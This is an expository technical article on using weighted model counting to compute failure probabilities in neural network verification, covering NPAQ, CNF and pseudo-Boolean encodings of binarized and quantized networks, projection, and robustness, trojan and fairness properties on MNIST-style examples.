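# Weighted model counting and input distributions in neural network verification

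## From counting failing inputs to computing a probability

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof, instead of testing on examples, to establish how a trained network behaves across a whole set of inputs. A verifier takes a network and a property, which is a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. The property usually describes a failure, such as an image that differs from a correctly classified one in at most three pixels but gets a different label. Most verifiers determine whether any failing input exists. Plain counting extends this by determining how many inputs fail. Weighted model counting, a technique from automated reasoning, extends plain counting by computing the probability of failure when inputs follow a distribution the user specifies.

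### Whether a network fails, and on how many inputs

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual contest, in which tools answer the yes/no question of whether a network has a counterexample. Each specification defines what counts as a counterexample. A tool proves the network correct by showing that no input meets this definition, and refutes it by producing one that does. A correct answer earns ten points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The score for a correct refutation does not depend on how many counterexamples exist.

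Whether any input fails is the right question for systems where a designer will accept no exceptions, such as the 45 small networks in one of the contest's benchmarks that issue turn advisories to aircraft. But Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, point out that designers more often make a statistical claim, that the system behaves well with high probability. A single counterexample does not contradict such a claim, and it is not very surprising, because training fits a network to data only approximately. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, call purely yes/no queries potentially uninformative for this reason, and their own benchmark supports this. It contains 960 queries, each testing whether a small change to an input can alter a network's classification.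 The answer is no for only 125 of them and yes for the other 835, regardless of how many inputs fail.

Baluta and colleagues therefore asked how many inputs satisfy the property. They illustrate the difference with networks small enough to check by hand. The first, f, takes three bits x₁, x₂ and x₃ and outputs 1 when x₃ is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. In logical notation, f = x₃ ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". An attacker wants the network to output 0 whenever x₃ = 1, so that x₃ works as a hidden trigger. An input therefore counts as a failure if x₃ = 1 and the output is 0. Only 001 (writing the bits in order) fails on f. The attacker then sets a single weight to zero, which disconnects x₂ from one neuron and changes f to f₂ = x₃ ∧ x₁. Both 001 and 011 fail on f₂.

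A yes/no verifier gives the same verdict on f and f₂, since each has a failing input. The counts, 1 and 2, show that the tampering had an effect.

### Failures as formulas

Eight inputs are easy to list, but a network that takes a 10-by-10 black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, so counting has to work on a compact description of the failing ones. A logical formula can serve as that description. The approach suits binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, a neuron receives bits x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight wᵢ of +1 or −1, adds a whole-number bias b, and outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0. This involves no floating-point arithmetic and therefore no rounding, so each neuron can be written as an exact logical statement about bits. Joining the statements for all the neurons to the property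 gives one formula for the failure.

Most solvers expect that formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a CNF formula is a set of clauses joined by "and". An assignment makes each variable true or false. An assignment that makes the formula true is called a satisfying assignment, or model, and model counting means computing the number of models.

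The failure of f, written over the inputs alone, is x₃ ∧ ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, which one of the eight assignments satisfies. The failure of f₂ is x₃ ∧ ¬x₁, which leaves x₂ free and so has two satisfying assignments. Formulas from realistic networks also contain many auxiliary variables for the values inside the network. The counter must not treat these as extra inputs, so it computes a projected count, which includes only distinct assignments to the input variables.

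### Why counting is hard

The satisfiability problem, SAT, is to decide whether a CNF formula has any satisfying assignment. It is the classic NP-complete problem. Its counting version, #SAT, is to count the satisfying assignments, and it is the classic complete problem for #P (read "sharp P"), the class of counting versions of NP problems. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in #P.

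Counting satisfying assignments seems much harder than deciding whether one exists. Fichte and Hecher (2024), in *The Model Counting Competitions 2021–2023*, cite the case of formulas with two literals per clause, where finding a satisfying assignment is easy but counting them all is #P-hard. They also cite Toda's theorem, which implies that the ability to count would be enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly broad complexity classes with NP near the bottom.

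Baluta and colleagues proved that counting solutions is as hard for formulas derived from binarized networks as for arbitrary CNF formulas. They did this by showing how to turn any CNF formula into such a network. Each clause becomes one neuron. Its inputs are the clause's variables, coded as +1 for true and −1 for false, with a weight of −1 on variables the clause negates and +1 on the others. For a clause of m literals, the weighted sum equals −m only if every literal is false, so a threshold just above −m makes the neuron behave as an "or" gate. A last neuron outputs 1 only if all the clause neurons do. The network therefore outputs 1 on exactly those inputs that satisfy the formula, so a fast way to count them would also solve #SAT quickly.

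A related construction shows that the yes/no question is also hard for ordinary networks. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that rewrites 100 random formulas, each with up to 100 variables, as networks with one hidden layer, so finding a counterexample means finding a satisfying assignment. The benchmark's proposer knows the right answers beforehand, so it can be used to test verifiers for bugs.

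### What an approximate count promises

Since exact counts are out of reach in general, Baluta and colleagues settle for estimates with an (ε, δ) guarantee. If the true count is N, the estimate c must satisfy

N / (1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε) N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Their default settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. For a true count of 1,000, the estimate then falls between 556 and 1,800 in at least four runs out of five.

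The probability in this guarantee comes from the counting algorithm's random choices, not from how likely any input to the network is. The two probabilities are easy to confuse once the count itself becomes a probability.

The error is relative, so a failure with 50 inputs among 2¹⁰⁰ gets the same proportional accuracy as one with 50 billion. This is the main attraction of the method for rare failures. However, the guaranteed range is rather wide. For a second network with a true count of 2,000, it runs from 1,111 to 3,600 and overlaps the first network's range, so at these settings the guarantee alone is not enough to tell which network has more failing inputs.

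Even approximate counting is hard. If the true count is zero, an estimate within a fixed factor of it must also be zero, so any counter with this guarantee also decides whether a satisfying assignment exists. Baluta and colleagues conclude from their reduction that no algorithm can produce such estimates for all binarized networks in polynomial time unless NP = RP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists think NP = RP is false. Practical counters call SAT solvers, programs that are often fast on the formulas people care about, although their speed can't be guaranteed in advance.

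The results so far are good for small networks. Baluta and colleagues' tool, NPAQ, solved 1,025 of 1,056 formulas within 24 hours each, on networks of up to about 51,000 parameters. Yang and colleagues later added certificates that a separate program can check. They certified the answers to 86% of their counting queries within 5,000 seconds each, compared with 4% for the best earlier method.

### The assumption inside the fraction

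Dividing each count by the number of possible inputs gives 1/8 for f and 2/8 for f₂. These fractions are probabilities of failure if every input is equally likely, as when a fair coin flip sets each bit. Baluta and colleagues invite readers to interpret the fractions this way, and they note that weighting all inputs equally "implicitly assumes a uniform distribution". They add that the framework could be extended to let users give different inputs different weights, which they leave as promising future work.

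Dudek, Fried and Meel (2020), in *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality*, attribute this restriction to the lack of weighted counting tools that could handle formulas of this size. (Meel also co-wrote the 2019 paper.) The formulas have on the order of 100,000 variables, at most 100 of them inputs to the network.

### The weighted count

Weighted model counting had already been developed in probabilistic inference, especially for computing with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of random variables and the dependencies between them. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) surveys that use. *Symbolic Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2019) calls weighted model counting the state of the art for certain classes of these networks.

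The definition needs one new ingredient, a literal weight: a number w(x) attached to the variable x being true, and another, w(¬x), attached to its being false. As Bryant (2025), in *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting*, sets it out, the weight of an assignment is the product of the weights of its literals, and the weighted count of a formula F is the sum of these products over the satisfying assignments:

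W(F) = Σ w(ℓ₁) · w(ℓ₂) · … · w(ℓₙ), summed over every assignment {ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ} that satisfies F.

If every literal has weight 1, each product is 1 and the sum is the ordinary model count. If every literal has weight 1/2, each product is (1/2)ⁿ and the sum is the model count divided by 2ⁿ, which is the uniform probability from the previous section. NPAQ's fractions are therefore weighted counts in which every literal has weight 1/2.

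Other choices give other distributions. Suppose that w(x) + w(¬x) = 1 for each variable. Multiplying out

(w(x₁) + w(¬x₁)) · (w(x₂) + w(¬x₂)) · … · (w(xₙ) + w(¬xₙ))

produces one term for each of the 2ⁿ assignments, and that term is the assignment's weight. Every bracket equals 1, so the weights of all the assignments add up to 1. They are the probabilities of a distribution in which each bit takes its value independently of the others, with xᵢ true with probability w(xᵢ). W(F) is then the probability that an input drawn from this distribution satisfies F, and if F describes a failure, it is the probability of that failure. If some pairs of weights do not add up to 1, dividing W(F) by the product of all the pair sums restores the reading as a probability, provided that the weights are nonnegative and no pair sums to zero. With unit weights every pair sums to 2, and the division by 2ⁿ reappears.

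Independence between bits is a strong assumption for pixels or census records, but it is much weaker than the uniform assumption, which also requires each bit to be equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### When the ranking turns over

Suppose now that the three bits of the example are not fair coins: x₁ is 1 with probability 0.9, x₂ with probability 0.1 and x₃ with probability 0.5. The literal weights are these numbers and their complements. Add a third network, h = x₃ ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), which is simply f with x₁ inverted on its way in. Only the four inputs with x₃ = 1 can meet the failure condition:

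| Input x₁x₂x₃ | Uniform probability | Probability under the new weights | Output of f | Output of f₂ | Output of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 0.125 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 0.125 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0.125 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0.125 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.045 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Failing inputs | | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Uniform probability of failure | | | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
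| Weighted probability of failure | | | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.405 |

The attacker's change from f to f₂ doubles the number of failing inputs. Under the new weights, it raises the probability of failure only from 0.045 to 0.05, an increase of about a ninth, because the added failing input, 011, is the least likely of the four.

The networks f and h each have one failing input, and f₂ has two. The input on which h fails is by far the most common one with the trigger, so h fails nine times as often as f and about eight times as often as f₂. Someone choosing between f₂ and h by the number of failing inputs would pick h, which is much worse for these users.

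Each of these figures is the probability that the trigger appears and the network outputs 0. A user may prefer to know how often the network fails when the trigger is present. This requires a second weighted count, for the formula x₃ alone, which is 0.5. Dividing each figure by 0.5 gives 9% for f, 10% for f₂ and 81% for h.

A count can mislead more when the weights are more unequal. In this example, the probability of a single failing input ranges from 0.005 to 0.405, a factor of 81. The ratio of the largest to the smallest weight of an assignment is called the tilt, and it grows quickly with the number of bits. Dudek and colleagues calculate that a mild bias, with weight 2/3 on each variable being true and 1/3 on its being false, gives a tilt of 2ⁿ for n input bits. For the smallest networks in their study, which have 66 input bits, the most likely input is therefore 2⁶⁶, or roughly 7 ×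 10¹⁹, times as probable as the least likely. With weights this unequal, a raw count of failing inputs puts almost no limit on the probability of failure.

Their study took up work that Baluta and colleagues had left for later by putting weights on the same 1,056 formulas. The weights were either 2/3 on every input variable or random multiples of 0.1. They served to test the counting method and were not fitted to the handwritten digits or census records on which the networks had been trained.

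## Encoding the network and the property so that the count is right

Unlike the example network f, which was given as a short formula, a trained binarized network is a list of weights, biases and normalization constants, many of them real numbers, that must be translated into clauses before a counter can use it. Baluta and colleagues automated this translation in NPAQ, which converts each neuron to a threshold on a sum of bits, each threshold to a circuit that sorts bits, and each circuit to CNF. A mistake at any of these stages is hard to notice, because a counter returns a plausible number for almost any formula.

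### From a neuron to a threshold

Binarized networks usually compute with −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. A hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its bias b. Batch normalization then subtracts a mean μ from the sum, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a factor α and adds an offset γ. The neuron outputs +1 if the result is at least 0 and −1 otherwise.

Baluta and colleagues work through a neuron of f whose three weights are all +1, with b = −2.0, μ = −0.37, σ = 1.0, α = 0.8 and γ = 2.0. It outputs +1 exactly when

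0.8 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2.0 + 0.37) + 2.0 ≥ 0.

Dividing by 0.8 and collecting the constants on the right gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −2.5 + 2.0 − 0.37 = −0.87. Now replace each x by a bit z that is 1 when x = +1 and 0 when x = −1, so that x = 2z − 1. The condition becomes 2(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) − 3 ≥ −0.87, or z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≥ 1.065. A sum of bits is a whole number, so this is the same as

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ ≥ 2.

The neuron is on when at least two of its three inputs are on. The threshold 2 replaces all five constants, and the replacement is exact. A rounding error could move the threshold by one only when a constant is very close to a whole number.

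Replacing a variable with its negation removes a negative weight. *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture* (Narodytska, Zhang et al., 2020) gives an example of a neuron that reduces to z₁ − z₂ + z₃ ≥ 1/2. Since −z₂ equals ¬z₂ − 1, this is z₁ + ¬z₂ + z₃ ≥ 3/2, so at least two of the three literals must be true. A negative α reverses the inequality, and α = 0 makes the output constant.

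The number of failing inputs depends on whether x₂ is removed before or after the conversion. In the tampered network f₂, the attacker removes z₂ from the converted inequality but keeps the bound at 2, so the condition becomes z₁ + z₃ ≥ 2 and the number of failing inputs rises from 1 to 2. Setting the weight of x₂ to zero before the conversion would give 2(z₁ + z₃) − 2 ≥ −0.87, and hence z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1. The network would then still compute f, and the number of failing inputs would stay at 1.

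The output of f is also a threshold, which is 1 when all five hidden neurons are on. A network with several classes outputs the class with the highest score. NPAQ compares the scores in pairs, and each comparison is another threshold.

### From a threshold to clauses

Writing "at least k of these n bits are 1" directly in CNF takes one clause for every set of n − k + 1 bits, which is about 10²⁹ clauses for 50 out of 100 bits. NPAQ instead uses a cardinality network, a circuit that sorts the bits so that the ones come first. At least k inputs are 1 exactly when the kth output, yₖ, is 1. The circuit follows the merge sort algorithm and consists of comparators, gates that take two bits and output the larger and the smaller. Each gate output gets an auxiliary variable, and a few clauses relate it to the gate's inputs.

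This encoding takes on the order of n log² c variables and clauses for n bits and a threshold of c. Baluta and colleagues treat c as bounded, so the size of the whole formula is linear in the size of the network.

### One input, two solutions

From here on, x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for bits again. The constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 from f₂ needs a single comparator, with y₁ as the larger output and y₂ as the smaller. A compact encoding requires y₂ to be true and keeps only the implications that this requirement depends on:

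y₂ → x₁,  y₂ → x₃,  y₁ → (x₁ ∨ x₃).

The first two implications force x₁ and x₃ to be 1. The third then holds whether y₁ is true or false, so the formula has two satisfying assignments for a single input.

The formula is equisatisfiable with the constraint, meaning that one has a solution exactly when the other does. That is enough for a yes/no verifier that uses a SAT solver, but a model counter returns 2 instead of 1.

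Dividing the count by a correction factor does not work in general, because some inputs may leave more auxiliary bits free than others. *Model Counting in Product Configuration* (2010), which counts the valid configurations of Mercedes-Benz vehicles, gives a small example. The formula a ∨ (b ∧ c) has five models. The usual way to put it into CNF is the Tseitin transformation, which introduces a new variable for b ∧ c. If the clauses make the new variable equivalent to b ∧ c, the result still has five models. If they require only that it imply b ∧ c, the result has six, because the assignment with a, b and c all true is counted twice and the other four once.

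A projected count, which ignores the auxiliary variables, solves this problem. *Projected Model Counting* (2015) states that projection is necessary unless the variables of interest determine all the others. For the comparator, the projected count on x₁ and x₃ is 1, which is correct.

### Equi-witnessability

Projection gives the right count only if the encoding has the right solutions to project. Baluta and colleagues call the condition equi-witnessability. Let φ be the original formula over a set of variables t, and let ψ be its encoding over a larger set that contains t. The two are equi-witnessable if:

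- every satisfying assignment of φ extends to a satisfying assignment of ψ, for some choice of the auxiliary variables; and
- every satisfying assignment of ψ, cut down to the variables in t, satisfies φ.

An encoding that meets both conditions preserves the count. Let S be the set of satisfying assignments of φ, and let P be the set of assignments obtained by restricting those of ψ to t. The first condition makes S a subset of P, so the encoding loses no solutions. The second makes P a subset of S, so the encoding adds none. The two sets are therefore equal, and the projected count, which is the size of P, is the number of satisfying assignments of φ.

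An encoding can violate the second condition and still give the right answer to a yes/no question. Suppose the clauses for the neuron worked out above let its output v₁ be 1 only when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, but do not force v₁ to be 1 when the threshold is met. The solver may then set v₁ to 0 for any input, which makes f output 0. All four inputs with x₃ = 1 now appear to fail, when only 001 does. The answer to "does any input fail?" is still correct, but the computed probability of failure rises from 0.125 to 0.5 under the uniform distribution, and from 0.045 to 0.5 under the weights in the earlier table. Projection does not correct the count, because the four inputs are distinct.

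NPAQ avoids this by defining each neuron's output with an implication in both directions. The inputs then determine the value of every neuron, and only bits inside the sorting circuits can remain free.

Baluta and colleagues also prove that equi-witnessable encodings can be joined by "and" if they share only original variables. This lets NPAQ encode each neuron separately. If the encodings of two neurons shared an auxiliary variable, one encoding might require it to be true and the other false for the same input, and the count would miss that input.

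### Where the weights go

The equality also holds for weighted counts. Because S and P are the same set, any function of the assignments to t has the same sum over both. The function can be a product of literal weights or the probability under any other input distribution.

The weights therefore belong on the input variables, and the auxiliary variables get none. In a counter that requires a weight for every literal, "none" means a weight of 1 for both true and false. Derkinderen (2024), in *Pruning Boolean d-DNNF Circuits Through Tseitin-Awareness*, notes that this preserves the weighted count after a Tseitin transformation, because each model of the original formula corresponds to exactly one model of the encoded formula. If some auxiliary bits are free, the counter must project them away as well. (Chain formulas, which imitate a weight by a count, are an exception, since their extra variables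 have to stay in the count.)

Two easy mistakes distort the probability in opposite directions. The first is to count without projection. If x₁ is true with probability 0.9 and x₃ with probability 0.5, the constraint x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 holds with probability 0.45. Without projection, the free bit y₁ doubles this to 0.9, which still looks plausible. The second mistake is to give every variable in the formula a weight of 1/2 to get a uniform distribution. Each auxiliary variable that the inputs determine then halves the answer, so ten of them divide it by 1,024. In a formula with millions of variables, the reported probability of failure would be practically zero.

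### Codes that stand for nobody

Even with a perfect encoding of the network, the count can include inputs that could never occur. For example, Baluta and colleagues use census data in which race has five categories, and they encode it in three bits. Three bits have eight possible patterns, so three patterns match no category. The network still produces an output for these patterns, and a counter will include them unless the formula rules them out. NPAQ adds this restriction to the property.

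The denominator must also be restricted to valid patterns, so the probability of failure is W(failure ∧ valid) / W(valid). Suppose five equally common categories are encoded in three fair bits, and the network fails for exactly one of them. The true probability of failure is 1/5. The failing pattern has probability 1/8, and dividing by the 5/8 that belongs to valid patterns gives 1/5. Without this division, the result would be 12.5% instead of 20%. If the network instead fails only on the three invalid patterns, an encoding without the restriction gives 37.5% when the true probability is zero.

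Other codes leave far more bit patterns unused. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses one-hot codes for categories, with one bit per category and exactly one of them on. For numbers it uses thermometer codes, in which the bits switch on in order as the value rises. Five one-hot bits have 5 valid patterns out of 32, and 20 thermometer bits have 21 out of 1,048,576. The paper adds a constraint that both kinds of code must be well formed. Without it, the paper's yes/no queries could produce an impossible counterexample, which a person might recognise on inspection. A count without the constraint could include impossible inputs, and the total would not reveal them.

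### Robustness, triggers and fairness

The property goes into the formula in the same way as the network. Baluta and colleagues write three kinds. For robustness, they fix a correctly classified input b with label y_b and allow at most k bits to change:

(b₁ ⊕ x₁) + … + (bₙ ⊕ xₙ) ≤ k  and  y ≠ y_b,

where ⊕ is 1 if its two bits differ. The left-hand part is one more threshold on a sum of bits.

For a trojan attack, such as the hidden trigger in f₂, they fix the pixels in a set M to the trigger's values t and ask for the attacker's label:

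xⱼ = tⱼ for every j in M,  and  y = the attacker's label.

In the running example, M contains only x₃, its trigger value is 1, and the attacker's label is 0.

Fairness requires two copies of the network. Both receive the same person, except that a sensitive feature such as gender has the value s₁ in one copy and s₂ in the other:

sensitive₁ = s₁,  sensitive₂ = s₂,  all other features equal,  and  y₁ = y₂.

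This version counts the people for whom the network's two outputs are the same, and the rest are failures. Replacing y₁ = y₂ with "y₁ is high income and y₂ is low" counts the changes in one direction, and the reverse condition counts those in the other.

If the encoding uses two copies, only one should carry the weights. If a bit is 1 with probability 0.9 and both copies carry its weight, its two possible values contribute 0.81 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, so the total is 0.82 instead of 1.

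The fairness queries also provide a check on the procedure. For any person, the two predictions are the same, or the first is higher, or the second is higher, so the three percentages should add up to 100. NPAQ estimated them separately for four networks and three sensitive features, and the twelve totals lie between 98.4 and 103.1. A doubled count would have shown up in the totals, which are much closer to 100 than the guarantee requires. However, an error that moves people from one outcome to another would not change them.

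### How far NPAQ scaled

NPAQ's 1,056 test formulas come from 84 models with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters and one to three hidden layers. Of the formulas, 960 concern robustness, 60 trojan attacks and 36 fairness. The formulas have up to about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses. Encoding a model takes at most a minute, and counting takes almost all the time. NPAQ finished 93.2% of the formulas within 12 hours each and 97.1% within 24. Of the 31 unfinished formulas, 27 came from the deepest of the four network designs. The number of solutions had little effect on the running time.

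The headline figure somewhat overstates how well NPAQ counts, because the robustness formulas have few enough possible inputs that a computer could run them all through such a small network one by one. In 600 of these formulas, at most two pixels of a 100-pixel image may change, which leaves 5,051 possible inputs. The others have at most about 75 million. The trojan and fairness formulas, with 2⁹⁶ and 2⁶⁶ possible inputs, are a better test of counting, and NPAQ solved 94.8% of them.

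### Keeping the neuron whole

Much of the later work tries to avoid the sorting circuits. A threshold is already a pseudo-Boolean constraint, which compares a sum of literals, each multiplied by a whole number, with a fixed number. A neuron v that is on exactly when x₁ + x₃ ≥ 2 takes two such constraints and no auxiliary variables:

x₁ + x₃ + 2·¬v ≥ 2  and  ¬x₁ + ¬x₃ + v ≥ 1.

*PBCounter* (Lai, Xu and Yin, 2023) computes weighted counts directly on pseudo-Boolean constraints, and it beat leading weighted CNF counters on three sets of benchmarks. *Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2024) adds projection to an exact but unweighted counter.

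These tools have not yet made exact counting practical for neural networks. Yang and colleagues tried PBCount, the exact counter from *Engineering an Exact Pseudo-Boolean Model Counter* (2023), on NPAQ's 960 robustness formulas. It solved none of them, while an exact CNF counter solved 424. Approximate counters solved more with every encoding, completing 770 formulas in CNF, 816 as pseudo-Boolean constraints, and 868 when the solver stored each neuron as a single constraint of its own type. All three approximate counters belong to the same family, so most of the difference between their results probably comes from the encoding. None of these runs used weights.

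### Networks designed for counting

A developer who controls the training can also make the network easier to count. Narodytska and colleagues let weights be zero as well as ±1, which removes literals from the thresholds. They also train neurons to be stable, meaning that bounds on the inputs prove the neuron always has the same output. The encoder can replace a stable neuron with a constant without changing the count if the bounds cover every input being counted.

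An ordinary binarized network of their design has 623,000 parameters, and the modified versions have 20,000 to 41,000 non-zero ones. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 96.5% to between 95.2% and 96.4%. An approximate counter solved between 70% and 100% of the robustness queries with known failures, depending on dataset and version, within 600 seconds each. The modifications may make the network easier to attack. In one comparison on the digits, training for stability raised the number of images open to attack from 13 to 43 in 100.

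Kresse and colleagues replace neurons with logic gates. Each gate has two inputs, and training selects one of the 16 possible Boolean operations for it. Encoding a gate exactly takes at most four clauses, and thresholds appear only at the end, where the network compares class scores. With three layers of 50 to 300 gates, a SAT solver settled nearly all their fairness queries within eight hours. They did not count solutions, and their encoding marks the winning class with a one-way implication. Anyone who wanted to count with this encoding would first need to check it against both conditions for equi-witnessability.

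### Counting for quantized networks

Most small devices run quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits rather than one. In *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*, Downing, Eiers and colleagues count failures for networks that use 8-bit numbers with four bits after the binary point. Their tool, VerQ2, treats each number as a whole number of sixteenths, so 2.75 becomes 44.

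Rounding could easily make such a count wrong. In sixteenths, 2.75 and 0.3125 are 44 and 5, so their product is 220 in units of 1/256. The network rounds this to the nearest sixteenth, which is 14, or 0.875. VerQ2 writes the rule exactly as a pair of integer inequalities, in which a sum e rounds to n when 16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8. Here 216 ≤ 220 < 232, so n can only be 14, and the new variable n therefore adds no extra solutions.

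VerQ2 then splits each neuron into three cases: at or below its lower limit, at or above the largest storable number, or in between. Every input follows exactly one path through these cases, so the tool can count each path separately and add the results. The number of paths can triple with every neuron, which limits the method to small networks.

VerQ2 gave an exact failure count for 119 of 160 queries about networks that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, and 114 of those 119 had no failures. In one query it found exactly 374 failures among 2,951,578,112 inputs. For the other 41 queries it could report only a minimum number of failures. Downing and colleagues count without weights, but VerQ2 finds failing inputs one at a time and excludes each from the next search, so a weighted version could add each input's probability instead of 1.

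*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) studies quantized networks using bit-vector formulas, whose variables are fixed-width blocks of bits, and shows that checking an assignment against such a formula takes polynomial time. Counting the satisfying assignments is therefore in #P, as it is for CNF, so long as the total number of bits grows only polynomially with the formula's size.

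## What a uniform count says about robustness

Once NPAQ could encode a network correctly, Baluta and colleagues used it to measure how often a small change to an image of a handwritten digit alters the network's label. Each percentage they report is the probability that the label changes when the altered image is drawn uniformly from those that differ from the original in a given number of pixels. Random noise usually follows a different distribution. A short calculation can convert some of the published percentages to probabilities under noise, but one of them does not show a number that the calculation needs.

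### Failures around 30 digits

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Baluta and colleagues shrank them from 28 by 28 grey pixels to 10 by 10 black-or-white ones and trained four networks, ARCH1 to ARCH4. They drew 30 test images at random. For each network and image, they estimated how many altered images the network mislabels, with separate counts for up to two flipped pixels and for three, four and five. Four counts for each of the 30 images on each of the four networks make 480 formulas.

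| Network | Neurons in each hidden layer | Accuracy on test images | Failures, up to 2 flips | Failures, 3 flips | Failures, 4 flips | Failures, 5 flips | Unfinished counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH1 | 100 | 76% | 11.10% | 16.47% | 17.48% | 22.27% | 0 |
| ARCH2 | 50, 20 | 79% | 15.63% | 21.74% | 23.69% | 27.91% | 0 |
| ARCH3 | 100, 50 | 80% | 10.25% | 14.85% | 16.28% | 24.04% | 4 |
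| ARCH4 | 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.15% | 16.03% | 21.17% | 38.70% | 22 |

The figures for three, four and five flips each cover only images with exactly that many flipped pixels. ARCH1, for example, has an average of 26,631 failures at three flips, which is 16.47% of the 161,700 ways to choose three pixels out of 100. The figure for up to two flips is an average of 561 failures out of 5,051 images: the original, 100 images with one flip and 4,950 with two.

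Baluta and colleagues conclude that ARCH1 has the fewest failing inputs for up to five flips, despite having the lowest accuracy. This is true of the total, which mostly reflects images with exactly five flips because they make up 95% of the images counted. But ARCH3 has a lower failure rate than ARCH1 at up to two flips, at exactly three and at exactly four.

Someone who picks one of the 5,051 images at random and submits it to ARCH1 succeeds 11.10% of the time, or about once in nine attempts. This is a reasonable model of a crude attacker. A more capable attacker searches directly for a failing image, so the number of failing images matters less than whether there are any.

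Neither attacker resembles ordinary noise. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that nearby inputs may not be equally likely, and that a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable in practice when nobody is attacking the system. They propose defining robustness as a probability under the distribution that produces the inputs. Given that two inputs drawn from this distribution lie close together, the distance between their outputs must, with probability at least 1 − ε, be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. If the true distribution is unknown, they suggest using a standard one, which can still be informative.

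### Flipping pixels at random

A simple standard distribution for black-and-white images flips each pixel independently with probability 0.01. On 100 pixels, this makes one flip on average. Any particular image with d flips then has probability

0.01ᵈ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵈ.

The probability of a given noisy image depends on how many pixels flip but not on which ones, so all images at the same distance from the original are equally likely. If the noise flips exactly three pixels, the probability that ARCH1 fails is therefore the published 16.47%, averaged over the 30 images. The published figures for four and five flips can be read the same way, and none of these probabilities depends on the noise level.

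The overall probability of failure is a weighted average of these rates:

P(failure) = Σ P(d flips) · r_d, summed over d = 0, 1, …, 100,

where r_d is the fraction of images with d flips that fail. P(d flips) comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the number of flips when 100 pixels flip independently with the same probability.

The published percentage for up to two flips can't be used in this way because it gives too much weight to images with two flips. They make up 98% of the images it covers, but when the noise flips at most two pixels, it flips exactly two only about 20% of the time. It flips one pixel about 40% of the time and none the remaining 40%.

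If the network classifies the original image correctly, then r₀ = 0. The average number of failing images with one flip, N₁, can be anything from 0 to 100, and the other 561 − N₁ failures must have two flips.

| Flipped pixels | Number of images | Probability under the noise | Failures of ARCH1 | Added to the probability of failure (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36.6% | none, by assumption | 0 |
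| 1 | 100 | 37.0% | N₁, not published | 0 to 37.0 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 18.5% | 561 − N₁ | 2.1 to 1.7 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 6.1% | 16.47% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 1.5% | 17.48% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.29% | 22.27% | 0.06 |
| 6 or more | all others | 0.05% | not counted | 0 to 0.05 |

If N₁ = 0, the sum is 2.1 + 1.00 + 0.26 + 0.06, or about 3.4%. If N₁ = 100, it is 37.0 + 1.7 + 1.00 + 0.26 + 0.06, or about 40%. The published counts are compatible with any probability in between. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the missing count at distance 1, where each failing image adds about 0.37 percentage points.

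The upper end is unrealistic because it would require every single-pixel change to every image to cause a failure. In all four networks the failure rate rises with distance, so it is reasonable to guess that one flip causes failures no more often than two flips do. If so, N₁ is at most about 11, and the probability of failure is between 3.4% and 7.5%. This range still spans about a factor of two, and it rests on a guess that the counts do not guarantee.

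N₁ is unlikely to be zero, judging by similar networks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, count failures exactly by converting the network into a decision diagram, a graph from which a program can read off the count quickly. They tested three networks with 100-pixel inputs on ten digit images each, searching for the largest number of pixel flips within which no image fails. In 18 of the 30 cases, a single flip was enough to cause a failure. They then repeated the search, allowing up to 3% of the images in range to fail. In 16 cases, the failure rate within one flip still exceeded 3%, so at least four of the 100 single-pixel changes caused a failure.

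The missing number would be easy to obtain by running the network on 100 altered versions of each of the 30 images, 3,000 runs in total. The archive *NPAQ Benchmarks* (2019) contains the trained models. The faster counter that Yang and colleagues built would not provide the number, because the formulas for up to two flips still combine one flip with two.

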